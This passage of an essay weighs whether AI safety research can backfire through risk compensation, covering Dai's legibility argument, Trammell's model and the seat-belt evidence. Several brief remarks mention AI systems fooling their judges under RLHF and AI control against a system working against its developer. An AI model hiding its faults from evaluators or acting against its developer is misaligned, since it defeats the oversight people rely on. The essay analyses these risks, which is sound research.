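Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, built an argument on this possibility in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a release while it is unsolved. An illegible problem is so obscure or hard to understand that they may well allow one anyway. Dai accepts that legibility is a matter of degree. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so release comes sooner and researchers have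 less time for the illegible problems. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

Suppose leaders will release a system once researchers solve the one problem leaders can see, which will take 6 years. A hidden problem will take 8, so there will be a dangerous period of 2 years when people use the system before that problem is solved. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in 4 years, the dangerous period doubles to 4 years. If someone instead gets leaders to understand the hidden problem, the leaders will wait the full 8 years and there will be no dangerous period. This is why Dai thinks making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. It also means that a researcher who has made one problem visible should usually move on to another hidden problem, since further work on the first now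 brings release closer.

Dai's examples of legible problems are models that express a wish to wipe out humanity or that help people build biological weapons. He was reluctant to give illegible examples, because most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them as unreal. His later list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people rely on them for safety research. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether this competence will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding and mathematics. Leaders might not notice the problem, because it is much harder for a company to check whether a philosophical answer is right than whether a program runs.

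Several commenters doubted that leaders would delay a release even over problems they understand. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems are likely to delay a release, but this narrows the argument. If leaders would delay a release over only two or three problems, work on the others doesn't hasten release, however well leaders understand them. One reader wrote that the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about stopping AI from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. If developers would release their systems with or without that protection, doing less work on it would leave the world less protected without delaying release.

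Another commenter called Dai's model "far too simplified" and applied it to the case that had prompted it, Dai's unease on hearing that Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, was joining Anthropic. The commenter thought a poor model spec, the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave, was extremely unlikely to slow the company down. On this view, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, and the spec would be worse. The commenter added that visible problems are often the easiest to solve because researchers can reproduce them in experiments. Dai had compared problems of equal difficulty, but in practice the hidden ones may be much harder.

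Work on a visible problem may also help solve a hidden one. Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. On this view, aligning current models builds knowledge and skills that researchers will need to align far more capable ones. Dai questions how strong the dependence is and asks whether even less visible problems would be safer to work on. In the invented timetable, Christiano's reply succeeds if work on the visible problem shortens the 8 years by at least as much as it shortens the 6.

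John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, was suspicious of Dai's argument for a more general reason. It has the form "this is a good thing, but people will respond badly to it, so we shouldn't do it". He said the standard answer to such arguments is that "good things are good", though he didn't necessarily endorse that answer. Dai asked whether he was equally suspicious of the argument against capabilities research, which seemed very similar. Wentworth replied that capabilities research directly builds something dangerous, and its harm depends much less on other people's mistakes. Dai answered that a more capable system also does harm only if somebody releases it too early or fails to secure it, and that people who build such systems defend their work this way. In effect, he was arguing that "good things are good" proves too much. Wentworth's distinction is real, but it is one of degree,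 and it doesn't show that people's reactions to safety work are small enough to ignore.

Wentworth had a different complaint, that work on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and his main example was RLHF. He didn't elaborate, but the robot that learned to fool its judges suggests how this might happen, since training on people's approval can reward a system for hiding its faults. The technique would cause this harm directly, even if no developer released anything sooner.

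The disagreement may depend on which problems leaders will understand when they have to decide whether to release an AI system. A commenter under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* traced much of Dai's reasoning to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagined a company close to releasing a transformative AI system and trying hard to handle the alignment problems, and asked what technical research he could do now to improve its plan. The commenter suggested that many researchers who work on current models expect the remaining problems to become obvious as systems grow more capable, in which case they would do best to have solutions ready. The commenter thought Dai was more pessimistic, especially about philosophical problems, which leaders might still not recognise when the system is ready for release.

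## The case that the answer depends on how a developer trades safety for capability

Most of the examples so far treat release as a yes-or-no decision. A developer can also choose how capable a system to release and how widely to deploy it. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* models this choice. In the model, safety work can raise the chance of survival, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how much the developer has to lose and how much safety concerns are holding it back.

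The model has one developer and one AI system, which either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or turns out to be safe. People outside the developer do all the safety work. The developer sees their work and then decides how capable to make the system.

That order matters because if the developer committed to a system first and the outsiders then made it safer, the developer couldn't compensate, and safety work could only help. Trammell suspects that people often think this way by default. He has outsiders do all the safety work so that crowding out can't affect the result.

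### The developer's choice

Write C for the system's capability, including how widely the developer deploys it, and S for the amount of safety work. Trammell assumes that the chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. More capability lowers P and more safety work raises it. With C = 1, for example, P is 0.61 if S = 2 and 0.78 if S = 4. At C = 0 survival is certain. (This needn't mean a world with no AI. When a reader objected that some useful AI poses no threat of existential catastrophe, Trammell replied that C = 0 stands for the most capable system of that kind.)

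The developer's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, is C + k if the system is safe and 0 after a catastrophe. Capability, C, is measured so that each unit adds one unit of utility. The constant k is how much more the developer values life without the risky system than catastrophe. It is positive for anyone who would rather do without the system than die, which presumably includes most people at AI companies. It is 0 for someone indifferent between the two and negative for someone who would rather die.

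The developer wants the highest expected utility it can get:

expected utility = exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Adding a little capability makes the second factor bigger and the first one smaller. A small increase in C raises C + k in the proportion 1/(C + k), and it lowers P in the proportion 1/S. The developer should keep going until these are equal, which happens when C + k = S, or

C = S − k

If S is less than k, even the first bit of risk isn't worth taking, and the developer stays at C = 0. Otherwise, putting this choice of C back into the survival formula gives

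P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen if k = 1 | Survival if k = 1 | Survival if k = 0 | Survival if k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Safety work doesn't change the chance of survival when k is 0, and lowers it when k is positive, which is the plausible case. It improves the chance only if the developer considers life without the system worse than death.

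We can also express this as an offset share. With k = 1, the risk of catastrophe is 39% at S = 2. Extra safety work that raises S to 4 would cut the risk to 22% if the developer stayed at C = 1, but the developer moves to C = 3 and the risk rises to 53%. The offset share is therefore 1.8. For the same increase in S, it is 1 when k is 0 and about 0.75 when k is −1.

Nobody should read these survival rates as forecasts. They follow from a formula that Trammell chose because it makes the calculus easy.

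### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to someone shopping for carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper. The shopper probably won't buy fewer carrots, but she may buy more or fewer potatoes. If the two vegetables are much the same to her, she will switch to carrots. If she likes a certain ratio of carrot to potato in her stew, she will spend some of her savings on potatoes.

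The developer chooses between capability and survival in the same way. Twice as much safety work lets it have twice the capability at the same chance of survival, so each gain in capability lowers that chance by less. Trammell compares safety work to carrot-farming technology, which a government should fund if it wants people to have more carrots.

How much the developer then raises capability, C, depends on k. When safety work, S, doubles, the developer wants C + k to double as well. If k is 0, C doubles and the chance of survival stays the same. If k is 1 and C starts at 1, C + k goes from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3 while S only doubles.

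A developer with a positive k has more to lose in a catastrophe, and it is the most careful of the three developers at every level of S in the table. But its extra care comes from k, and k matters less as the system becomes more valuable. At S = 2, the developer would lose 2 units of utility in a catastrophe, half of which come from the system. At S = 10, it would lose 10 units, 9 of which come from the system, so it behaves almost like a developer with a k of 0.

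Some changes to the survival formula alter the size of the effect but not its direction. In the comments, Trammell tried P = 1 − C²/S, under which the first increases in capability add hardly any risk. With k = 0, the developer still offsets any increase in S completely, but survival stays at 0.67 instead of 0.37. If we apply the same formula to k = 1, raising S from 5 to 16 lowers survival from 0.80 to 0.75. The developer still more than offsets the added safety, but the loss is much smaller than in the table.

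### What happens at the ceiling

So far the developer could always gain by adding capability. Trammell considers this unrealistic because more capable systems cost more. At any given time there is a ceiling, a level of capability beyond which the developer would gain nothing even if safety were no concern.

If the ceiling is C = 3 and k stays at 1, the results match the uncapped case until S = 4, when the developer reaches the ceiling. C then stays at 3, so further safety work lowers the risk with no offset. At S = 10 the chance of survival is 0.74, compared with 0.41 without a ceiling. The relation between safety work and survival is therefore U-shaped, because the chance of survival falls from 1 at S = 1 to 0.47 at S = 4 and then rises.

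It can take a lot of work to get out of the dip. Researchers who start at S = 2, where survival is 0.61, have to get past S = 6 before survival rises above its starting level. If they stop at S = 5, survival is only 0.55. With a ceiling of 30, they would have to get past S = 60. However much work they do, survival never quite returns to 1, its level before the developer took any risk.

Trammell's results don't carry over so neatly to another survival formula, P = S/(C + S), though he says they hold for it too. Under that formula, once S exceeds k, the developer gains from every increase in capability, so only a ceiling can stop it. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the developer jumps from zero capability to 3 as soon as S passes 1. Survival drops from 1 to 0.25, but further safety advances raise it, to 0.40 at S = 2 and 0.77 at S = 10. Here safety work does harm only when it first makes the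 developer willing to take the risk. That is a much narrower worry than a steady decline in survival, and it looks a lot like the dangerous valley.

Aircraft are Trammell's example of the U shape. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, he argues, nobody would use them, and there would be even fewer crashes than there are now. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* has a similar example, in which people who can't build reliable planes give up flying, especially after the first accidents. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Flying was near its ceiling by then, since even the most reckless flying would offer passengers little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video. (Trammell counts total crashes on the way down the U and crashes per flight on the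 way up, so the example fits the model only loosely.)

Trammell thinks heroin is far from its ceiling. It is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. It also causes fewer deaths than alcohol. If someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, he expects it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people. This is only a thought experiment, but he suspects distance from the ceiling also largely explains why stock-car racers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers.

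In the model, compensation stops completely at the ceiling, which Trammell himself finds suspicious. He doubts that making planes 1% safer would make pilots 1% more careless, but he expects they would become a little more careless. A real developer close to its ceiling would probably also offset a small part of each safety gain.

### Delay

A developer needs time to build a more capable system, and until it does, a new safety technique lowers risk with no offset. Suppose a system in use carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per month and a technique cuts this to 0.5%. A year later the developer replaces the system with one that carries 1.2% a month even with the technique. From then on the offset share is 1.4. But the technique lowered cumulative risk by about 6 percentage points in the first year, and the new system adds only 0.2 points a month more than the original would have without the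 technique, so it takes another 30 months to cancel that reduction. Cumulative risk is therefore lower with the technique for three and a half years.

Whether delay helps this much depends on how the risk arises. In Trammell's model, catastrophe comes immediately or never, so continuing to use an existing system can't become safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, separates two dangers. "State hazard" is the danger of having a system in use, which builds up month by month. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares state hazard to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

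In the example, the entire reduction in risk comes from state hazard. If most of the danger lies in the steps, how much people know about safety at each step matters more. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety research produces knowledge that lowers both hazards at every later level of capability. A developer that goes slowly reaches each level with more knowledge but spends more months there, so slowing down reduces risk only if the extra knowledge lowers risk by more than the extra months raise it.

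A temporary gain could also last long enough to matter. Under the same model's assumptions, a developer going at full speed takes 18 months to get through the "takeoff period", which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the invented example, the technique would still have lowered total risk at the end of those 18 months.

Delay also makes compensation hard to detect. A researcher who sees no change in the pace of development a month after publishing a safety paper may wrongly conclude that nobody will respond. Trammell thinks the same problem affects studies of driving, because drivers take time to notice that fewer of their friends are getting hurt, and speed limits take time to change.

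### Misperception

Collman worried about developers that overestimate what safety work has achieved. In Trammell's model, the effect of overestimating depends on the kind of mistake. If a developer always believes the amount of safety work is double its true level, it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, survival is 0.22, compared with 0.61 if the developer's estimate were accurate. But more safety work still lowers survival if k is positive and raises it if k is negative.

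The result is different if the developer misjudges how much the additional work has helped. When S rises from 1 to 4, a developer with a k of 0 keeps survival at 0.37 if it judges the rise correctly. If it thinks S has reached 16, it chooses C = 16 and survival falls to 0.02. If it thinks S has only reached 2, it chooses C = 2 and survival rises to 0.61.

Trammell therefore recommends safety work that is more effective than people believe. Secret work would in theory be better still, but a developer usually has to know about a technique to use it. He also suggests telling developers when a system is riskier than they think, for example by testing it for dangerous behaviour.

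The commenter who saw no meaningful restraint among developers thought that much technical research already helps different developers reach similar views about how large the risk is, which makes it less likely that one of them will press ahead because its estimate is unusually low. Trammell welcomed this and said that, if it is true, concern about risk compensation can just be a reason to make sure it stays true. A reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* similarly argued that trying to solve a problem that leaders only partly understand is probably a good way to help them understand it better.

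### Which systems the work makes safer

Some safety techniques mainly improve the system a developer was going to release anyway, while others mainly improve the more dangerous system it was holding back. So they don't all reduce how much safety a developer gives up to gain capability.

For example, suppose a developer can release either a modest system, worth 11 units of utility if all goes well, or a more capable one, worth 12. A catastrophe is worth 0. The modest system has a 1% chance of causing one and the capable system has a 10% chance. The developer expects 10.89 units from the modest system and 10.80 from the capable one, so it releases the modest one.

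A project that halves the modest system's risk doesn't change that decision, and the public's risk falls from 1% to 0.5%. A project that cuts the capable system's risk from 10% to 8% raises that system's expected utility to 11.04, so the developer switches to it and the public's risk rises from 1% to 8%. If the developer had already been going to release the capable system, the second project would have lowered the public's risk from 10% to 8%.

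Trammell concludes that, other things equal, researchers should prefer work that makes the next planned release much safer without doing the same for systems that developers are afraid to release. But other things may well not be equal, because work on systems that are years away is less likely to crowd out somebody else's work. *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar point about highly theoretical research, which plausibly nobody else would do, whereas an extra empirical project adds less to the total. So the research that crowds out the least other work may also provoke the most risk compensation.

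The developer's k also matters here. Trammell suggests that life without AI may be better in the US than in China, since the US is richer. If the two countries are building different kinds of system, work that makes capability easier to achieve should lead to more compensation in the US. He adds that the reverse is true if the relevant decision-makers in China have better lives than those in the US. Where compensation looks likely to be strong, he suggests pushing for policies that both require more safety work and cap capability.

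### How large Trammell expects the effect to be

Trammell's model shows that rational users can more than offset a safety gain, though he thinks people commonly assume they will offset at most part of it. We should typically expect the offset to exceed the gain if the developer prefers life without the system to catastrophe and is far below its ceiling.

He nevertheless thinks that compensation is probably partial in most cases. Researchers who study safety measures usually find some benefit. He expects this because people respond late and because one or both of his conditions may not hold. He thinks distance from the ceiling is the more likely one to be missing. Many studies find little compensation, but he rejects the view that this makes it a purely theoretical idea. In a well-known thought experiment, drivers who lose their seat belts and have metal spikes on their steering wheels pointing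 at their chests would obviously drive more carefully.

He gave no estimate for AI and said that nothing in his essay was specific enough to settle any particular case. He tentatively agreed with the commenter that developers weren't showing much restraint in 2024, but thought this might well change if they could build systems that offered utopia but carried a large risk.

### What the model leaves out

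The model has only one developer, but rivals can make a difference. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the leading firm may race to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pause until safety or its rival catches up.

Trammell's model also gives every catastrophe the same cost, which suits human extinction but not smaller disasters. A more capable system may do more damage when it fails. *AI Safety* assumes this and that the system, like the climber with her chalk, is certain to fail eventually, so the paper concludes that nobody should provide the safety measure. This doesn't follow if failure is uncertain, because safety work might prevent it altogether, and a small chance of a bad accident may be better than a large chance of a milder one. A developer that had to pay for the extra damage would also have a reason to hold back.

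Finally, the developer considers only its own expected utility, which safety work never lowers. With k = 1, that utility rises from 1.2 at S = 2 to 1.9 at S = 4, even though the probability of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. Like the driver with better brakes, the developer gave up the lower risk for something it valued more. Anyone who shared its preferences and beliefs would welcome the safety work.

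Other people may have more to lose than the developer. Suppose that life without the system is worth 10 units to society, including future generations, and that the system is worth as much to society as to the developer. Society's expected utility then falls from 6.7 to 6.1 over the same step, and it would have been 10 if the developer had taken no risk. Critics who argue that safety work is harmful because it lowers the chance of survival therefore also need to believe that the developer values survival too little or misjudges the risk.

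One commenter doubted that values were the main problem. He thought the leaders of an AI company and outside safety researchers mostly disagree about the facts. He said he would struggle to tell them apart by their preferences alone, because many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from advanced AI. Trammell thought that if one person cared mainly about the next few decades and another about the whole future, he could guess a fair bit better than chance which of them worked on capabilities and which on safety. But he agreed that disagreement about the facts might matter more.

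### When usefulness also lowers risk

Extra capability can protect people if it helps a careful developer prevent harm by others. Buck Shlegeris discussed this possibility in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). He imagines a "rushed reasonable developer" that fully shares the preferences and beliefs of someone worried about safety, but has to build and deploy AI because of its circumstances. It might, for instance, have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up.

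Such a developer faces both "action risk", the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, and "inaction risk", the chance that other people cause one. Suppose these are 10% and 20%, or roughly 30% together. A new technique would cut action risk to 5%, for a total of 25%. The developer responds by using its AI much more widely, which raises action risk to 8% but cuts inaction risk to 14%, for a total of 22%. The offset share is 0.6 for action risk alone but −0.6 for total risk, because the wider use reduced total risk further.

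This works only if the developer is right about the benefits. If wider use had cut inaction risk only to 18%, the total would have been 26%, and the developer would have done better to hold back. Developers also have an obvious motive to think the world needs them to stay ahead.

A commenter pointed out that someone who cares equally about both risks should want the developer to trade them one for one. If the developer already does this, better safety techniques are welcome, but pressing it to give up more usefulness for safety is counterproductive. The commenter thought real AI companies create too much action risk, so it makes sense to ask them for more safety. That could change if, for example, a company refused to hand work over to AI systems even though handing it over would lower total risk.

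Shlegeris also describes an effect opposite to risk compensation. If each further bit of progress is worth less to a developer than the last, it will be willing to give up more progress for safety as it becomes more capable. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread to other companies through products, new employees, conversations at parties and hacking.

He then turns to a developer that cares much less about these risks but will make some concessions, perhaps because valuable employees could quit. In the simplest case, it gives up a fixed amount of usefulness, and the employees choose how to use this "safety budget". Better techniques then increase safety, and the developer doesn't trade any of that gain for more usefulness.

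The offset share can depend entirely on this rule. Suppose a system carries a 4% risk if its developer takes no precautions, and the risk halves for every 10% by which the developer slows its work. If the developer budgets for a 20% slowdown, the risk is 1%. Researchers then find a technique that halves the risk for every 5%. A developer that keeps its 20% budget can now cut the risk to 0.25%, so the offset share is 0. A developer that keeps its risk at 1% slows down by 10% instead of 20%, so the offset share is 1. Trammell's developer follows neither rule, since it weighs risk against capability again each time.

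A developer under pressure from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff may not follow any of these rules. It will do whatever most easily satisfies those people, which may have little to do with safety. Redwood Research considers such cases plausibly more important than the simple bargain with employees. Shlegeris has favoured AI control, which aims to prevent a catastrophe even if an AI system is working against its developer, partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than they can check alignment.

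Shlegeris doubts that a legal limit on risk will solve the problem. He expects AI companies to impose something like a 10 or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, and he thinks governments that agreed with him would do something far more drastic than debate whether to allow 10% or 20%. If a company meets an official limit, he will almost certainly suspect that the risk assessment is wrong, not that the limit is too high. Under such a limit, a technique that lowered the assessed risk more than the actual risk would let the company release a more dangerous system.

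## What happened after seat belts and other safety measures

In his objection, Shah assumes that earlier safety work did more good than harm, even though people reacted to it. Some economists have denied this, most famously about the example he chose. In 1975 Sam Peltzman concluded that American car safety rules, including the one that put seat belts in every car, had not reduced road deaths.

### Peltzman's study of car safety rules

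In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in cars. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a sympathetic summary of Peltzman's work, lists five of them. Every occupant had to have a seat belt, and the instrument panel had to be padded. The steering column had to absorb energy in a crash, the windshield had to resist penetration, and the brakes had to have a dual system. Engineers' estimates, which assumed that people would drive as before, implied that yearly deaths would have been 20% higher without these features, according to Peltzman's abstract (quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*).

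Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the federal rules. He took national figures for 1947 to 1965, before the rules, and related the death rate to income, the cost of an accident, driving speed, alcohol consumption, the number of young drivers and a general trend. He then used this relationship to project the death rate up to 1972. If the rules had saved lives, the actual rate should have been clearly below the projection, but the two were about the same.

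Peltzman concluded that the offset was "virtually complete". The national figures suggested that fewer car occupants had died, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had increased. A comparison between states didn't show this shift. Peltzman argued that drivers trade safety for "driving intensity", which includes speed and thrills. Safer cars let them drive more intensely at the same risk to themselves, while pedestrians get no extra protection.

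Peltzman's offset includes both risk compensation and the safety that people would have bought without any law. If half of all buyers would have chosen a padded instrument panel anyway, requiring one added nothing for them. This makes the rules less valuable than the engineers thought, even though nobody has taken more risk.

It also took a smaller increase in dangerous driving to cancel the benefit than the seat belt figures suggest. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the features, a 20% increase was enough, compared with an 82% increase for someone wearing a belt. The rules required cars to have belts but didn't require people to wear them. As late as the 1980s and 1990s, in American states with no belt law, only about 30% of people in the front seats wore one.

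Peltzman was more cautious elsewhere. In his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking". Decades later, in the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he described the study as "primitive" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still thought the theory was right, though he has never advised anyone not to wear a seat belt, and he said his critics mainly disputed how large the response is in particular cases.

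### What happened when others changed the method

A projection of this kind is reliable only if the equation behind it is. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports an attempt to reconstruct Peltzman's equations for the national figures, which turned out to be too unstable to use for prediction. Some of his variables seemed arbitrary, some were correlated with each other, and his conclusions about young drivers didn't match how often they were actually in accidents.

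In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson argued that Peltzman had combined types of deaths that should have been analyzed separately and had used poor stand-ins for some variables. For example, far more Americans were riding motorcycles by the early 1970s, so more riders would have died even if car drivers had behaved exactly as before. Robertson reran the same model after allowing for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved and removing the stand-ins he thought were distorting the results. He estimated that the rules had reduced deaths, and found no effect on pedestrian deaths and no evidence of riskier driving.

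Other studies reached conclusions between these two. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) made new estimates from time-series data and found some offsetting, but the engineering effects seemed to "swamp" it. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) showed that Peltzman's result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in his model. Their own analysis suggested that the standards saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

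A year later, Christopher Garbacz re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) and found little or no offsetting. But in the early 1990s, Garbacz used different data on how many people wore belts and accepted that drivers were compensating. It isn't surprising that the field couldn't agree when one researcher had reached both conclusions.

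The critics' estimates could also overstate the benefits of the standards. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978. He compared cars that had to meet the federal standards with cars that didn't, adjusting for the type and age of the vehicle, and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists had also fallen somewhat, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. But nearly every car without the required features was old by then, and people who drive old cars may differ from people who drive new ones.

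Evans, the traffic researcher who defined the engineering effect of a safety change, was scathing about two much-cited studies of vehicle regulation, one of them by Robertson. From the same data, one had found absurdly high benefits and the other none, and he called both "the triumph of zeal over science". (He repeated this while answering a review by Robertson, so he was hardly a neutral party.)

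Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) counted the results differently from Robertson. They wrote that most economists' tests had found evidence of offsetting, but that these tests used totals for whole countries or states. Such totals can't show whether the people who got safer cars were the ones who began driving more dangerously.

NHTSA estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 American lives from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012 alone. These figures don't settle the matter either, because the agency starts with the crashes that happened and estimates how many more people would have died in them without the technology. A driver who crashes because his seat belt made him careless, and survives because he was wearing it, counts as a life saved.

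### Risk homeostasis

Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman, with a theory of risk homeostasis that implies a full offset every time. He thought people compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. Only measures that lower the level of risk people accept, such as rewards for driving without accidents, could then reduce accidents for long.

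The geographer John Adams compared the process to a thermostat whose setting varies from person to person. The rewards of risky behaviour encourage people to take more risk, while their own and other people's accidents make the world seem more dangerous and encourage them to take less. His version is looser than one with a fixed target, because a person's setting can change.

People can also return to the same level of risk without having any target. LibreTexts shows this with a simple model of a driver. Let x be the chance of an accident and let S stand for how safe the car is. Driving intensity is then S × x, because a safer car allows more intensity for the same risk. The driver wants more intensity and less risk, and chooses x to get the highest value of

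utility = (1 − x) × S × x

Whatever S is, the best choice is x = 0.5. If the car becomes twice as safe, an engineer who assumes unchanged driving expects the risk to fall to 25%. The driver doubles the intensity instead, and the risk stays at 50%. (The risks are absurdly high to make the effect easy to see on a graph.)

A ceiling on driving intensity changes this result, as a ceiling does in Trammell's model. If traffic prevents any intensity above 0.6, the driver of the safer car drives at 0.6, the risk is 30%, and the offset share is only 0.2. LibreTexts warns that nobody knows how many drivers have preferences like those in the model, and that only data can show how large the offset is.

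Wilde liked to cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Accidents fell sharply, apparently because people were being careful, and returned to their earlier trend within about two years. This shows that people adjust to how dangerous the road seems, but not that they adjust completely. The switch also wasn't a safety device that made each mile less dangerous.

The long fall in death rates, which Pless cited against the theory, is a bigger problem for it. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.17 in 2017. LibreTexts reports the same pattern in deaths per head of population, per licensed driver and per registered vehicle. These other measures matter because supporters of risk homeostasis have argued that deaths per mile is the wrong measure, since people may use safer cars to drive further. If supporters instead explain the fall by saying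 that Americans' target level of risk fell too, and the target can move whenever the death rate does, the theory no longer predicts anything about the next safety measure.

LibreTexts takes the same figures as a sign of partial compensation, arguing that deaths should have fallen further given how much cars improved. That is possible, but it doesn't estimate how far they should have fallen, and it mentions phones as a suspected reason for the rise in deaths after 2014.

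### Seat belt laws in the American states

Laws that require people to wear seat belts allow a better test than the rules Peltzman studied, because they change how many people use the belts already in their cars, and American states passed them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and by 1997 only New Hampshire had none.

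They looked separately at deaths among people inside cars and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A car's seat belts can affect people outside it only by changing how the driver behaves, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in the second group should rise as belt use rises.

The main difficulty is that people are more likely to buckle up where roads or weather are bad, and those places have more deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore compared each state with itself over time. They then used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced, reasoning that the date of a law depended mostly on politics and the legislative calendar. The table gives the estimated change in the death rate for a 1% rise in belt use.

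| Method | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison across states and years | +0.11% | +0.16% |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.05% | −0.12% |
| Only changes in use caused by the laws | −0.13% | −0.04% (could easily be zero) |

In the first row, seat belts appear to increase deaths among the people who wear them as well as among pedestrians. Cohen and Einav think that mistakes of this kind explain why some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in his later work, found compensation. After correcting for the mistake, they found no significant effect on deaths outside the car. They also found no significant effect on the number of accidents, using figures from 17 states over six years.

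"No significant effect" still leaves room for a modest offset, though not one that comes close to cancelling the benefit. In the version of the calculation shown in the table, the best estimate is a slight fall in deaths outside cars, and the upper end of the 95% range is about 20 extra deaths for every 100 lives saved inside them. In another version, which relates the death rate directly to the level of belt use, the best estimate is about 13 extra deaths outside cars per 100 lives saved inside them, with a 95% range that includes zero and extends to about 40. Both ranges treat the number of lives saved inside cars as exact.

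Belts did save fewer lives than the government had claimed. NHTSA estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav estimated about 1,500 to 3,000. If risk compensation explained the whole gap, the offset share would be between 0.46 and 0.73. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to NHTSA's reliance on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes, which differs from belt use observed at the roadside. The lack of extra pedestrian deaths fits their explanation, but it doesn't quite rule out that drivers compensated in ways that endangered only themselves, such as by taking bends too fast on empty roads.

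In one version of the analysis, however, deaths among people outside cars were about 8% higher after states passed laws with primary enforcement, which lets the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. (With secondary enforcement, they have to stop the driver for something else first.) The increase disappeared in the other version, and Cohen and Einav thought something other than belt use had caused it, but they couldn't say what.

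*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study with data up to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. It also used newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and years. Primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9%. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the model. The puzzling 8% rise was no longer statistically significant once the later years were included.

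However, they did find some evidence of compensation when they gave more weight to states with more people. In three of four such models, deaths outside cars rose after a state moved from secondary to primary enforcement. They found no such rise in their main models, which count every state equally. It's hard to know which result to trust, because a measure of the effect on the average American should arguably give California more weight than Wyoming, but a few large states can then largely determine the result.

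If drivers became careless gradually, over several years, the benefit of a seat belt law should shrink. In their main analysis, however, deaths in cars were about 5% lower in the year a primary law took effect and about 9% lower after four or more years. Belt use may have kept rising in those years, which could hide some growing carelessness, but the gain shows no sign of disappearing.

We can roughly estimate the offset among car occupants. Before the laws, about 31% of front-seat occupants wore belts, and primary laws raised this by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, and the new wearers were typical car occupants, deaths should have fallen by about 11.5%. The actual fall of 5 to 9% implies an offset share of about 0.2 to 0.6. This probably overstates the compensation. Cohen and Einav cite research showing that cautious people, who were already at lower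 risk, are more likely to obey belt laws. Most of the laws also covered only the front seats, while the death figures include people in the back.

### Britain's seat belt law

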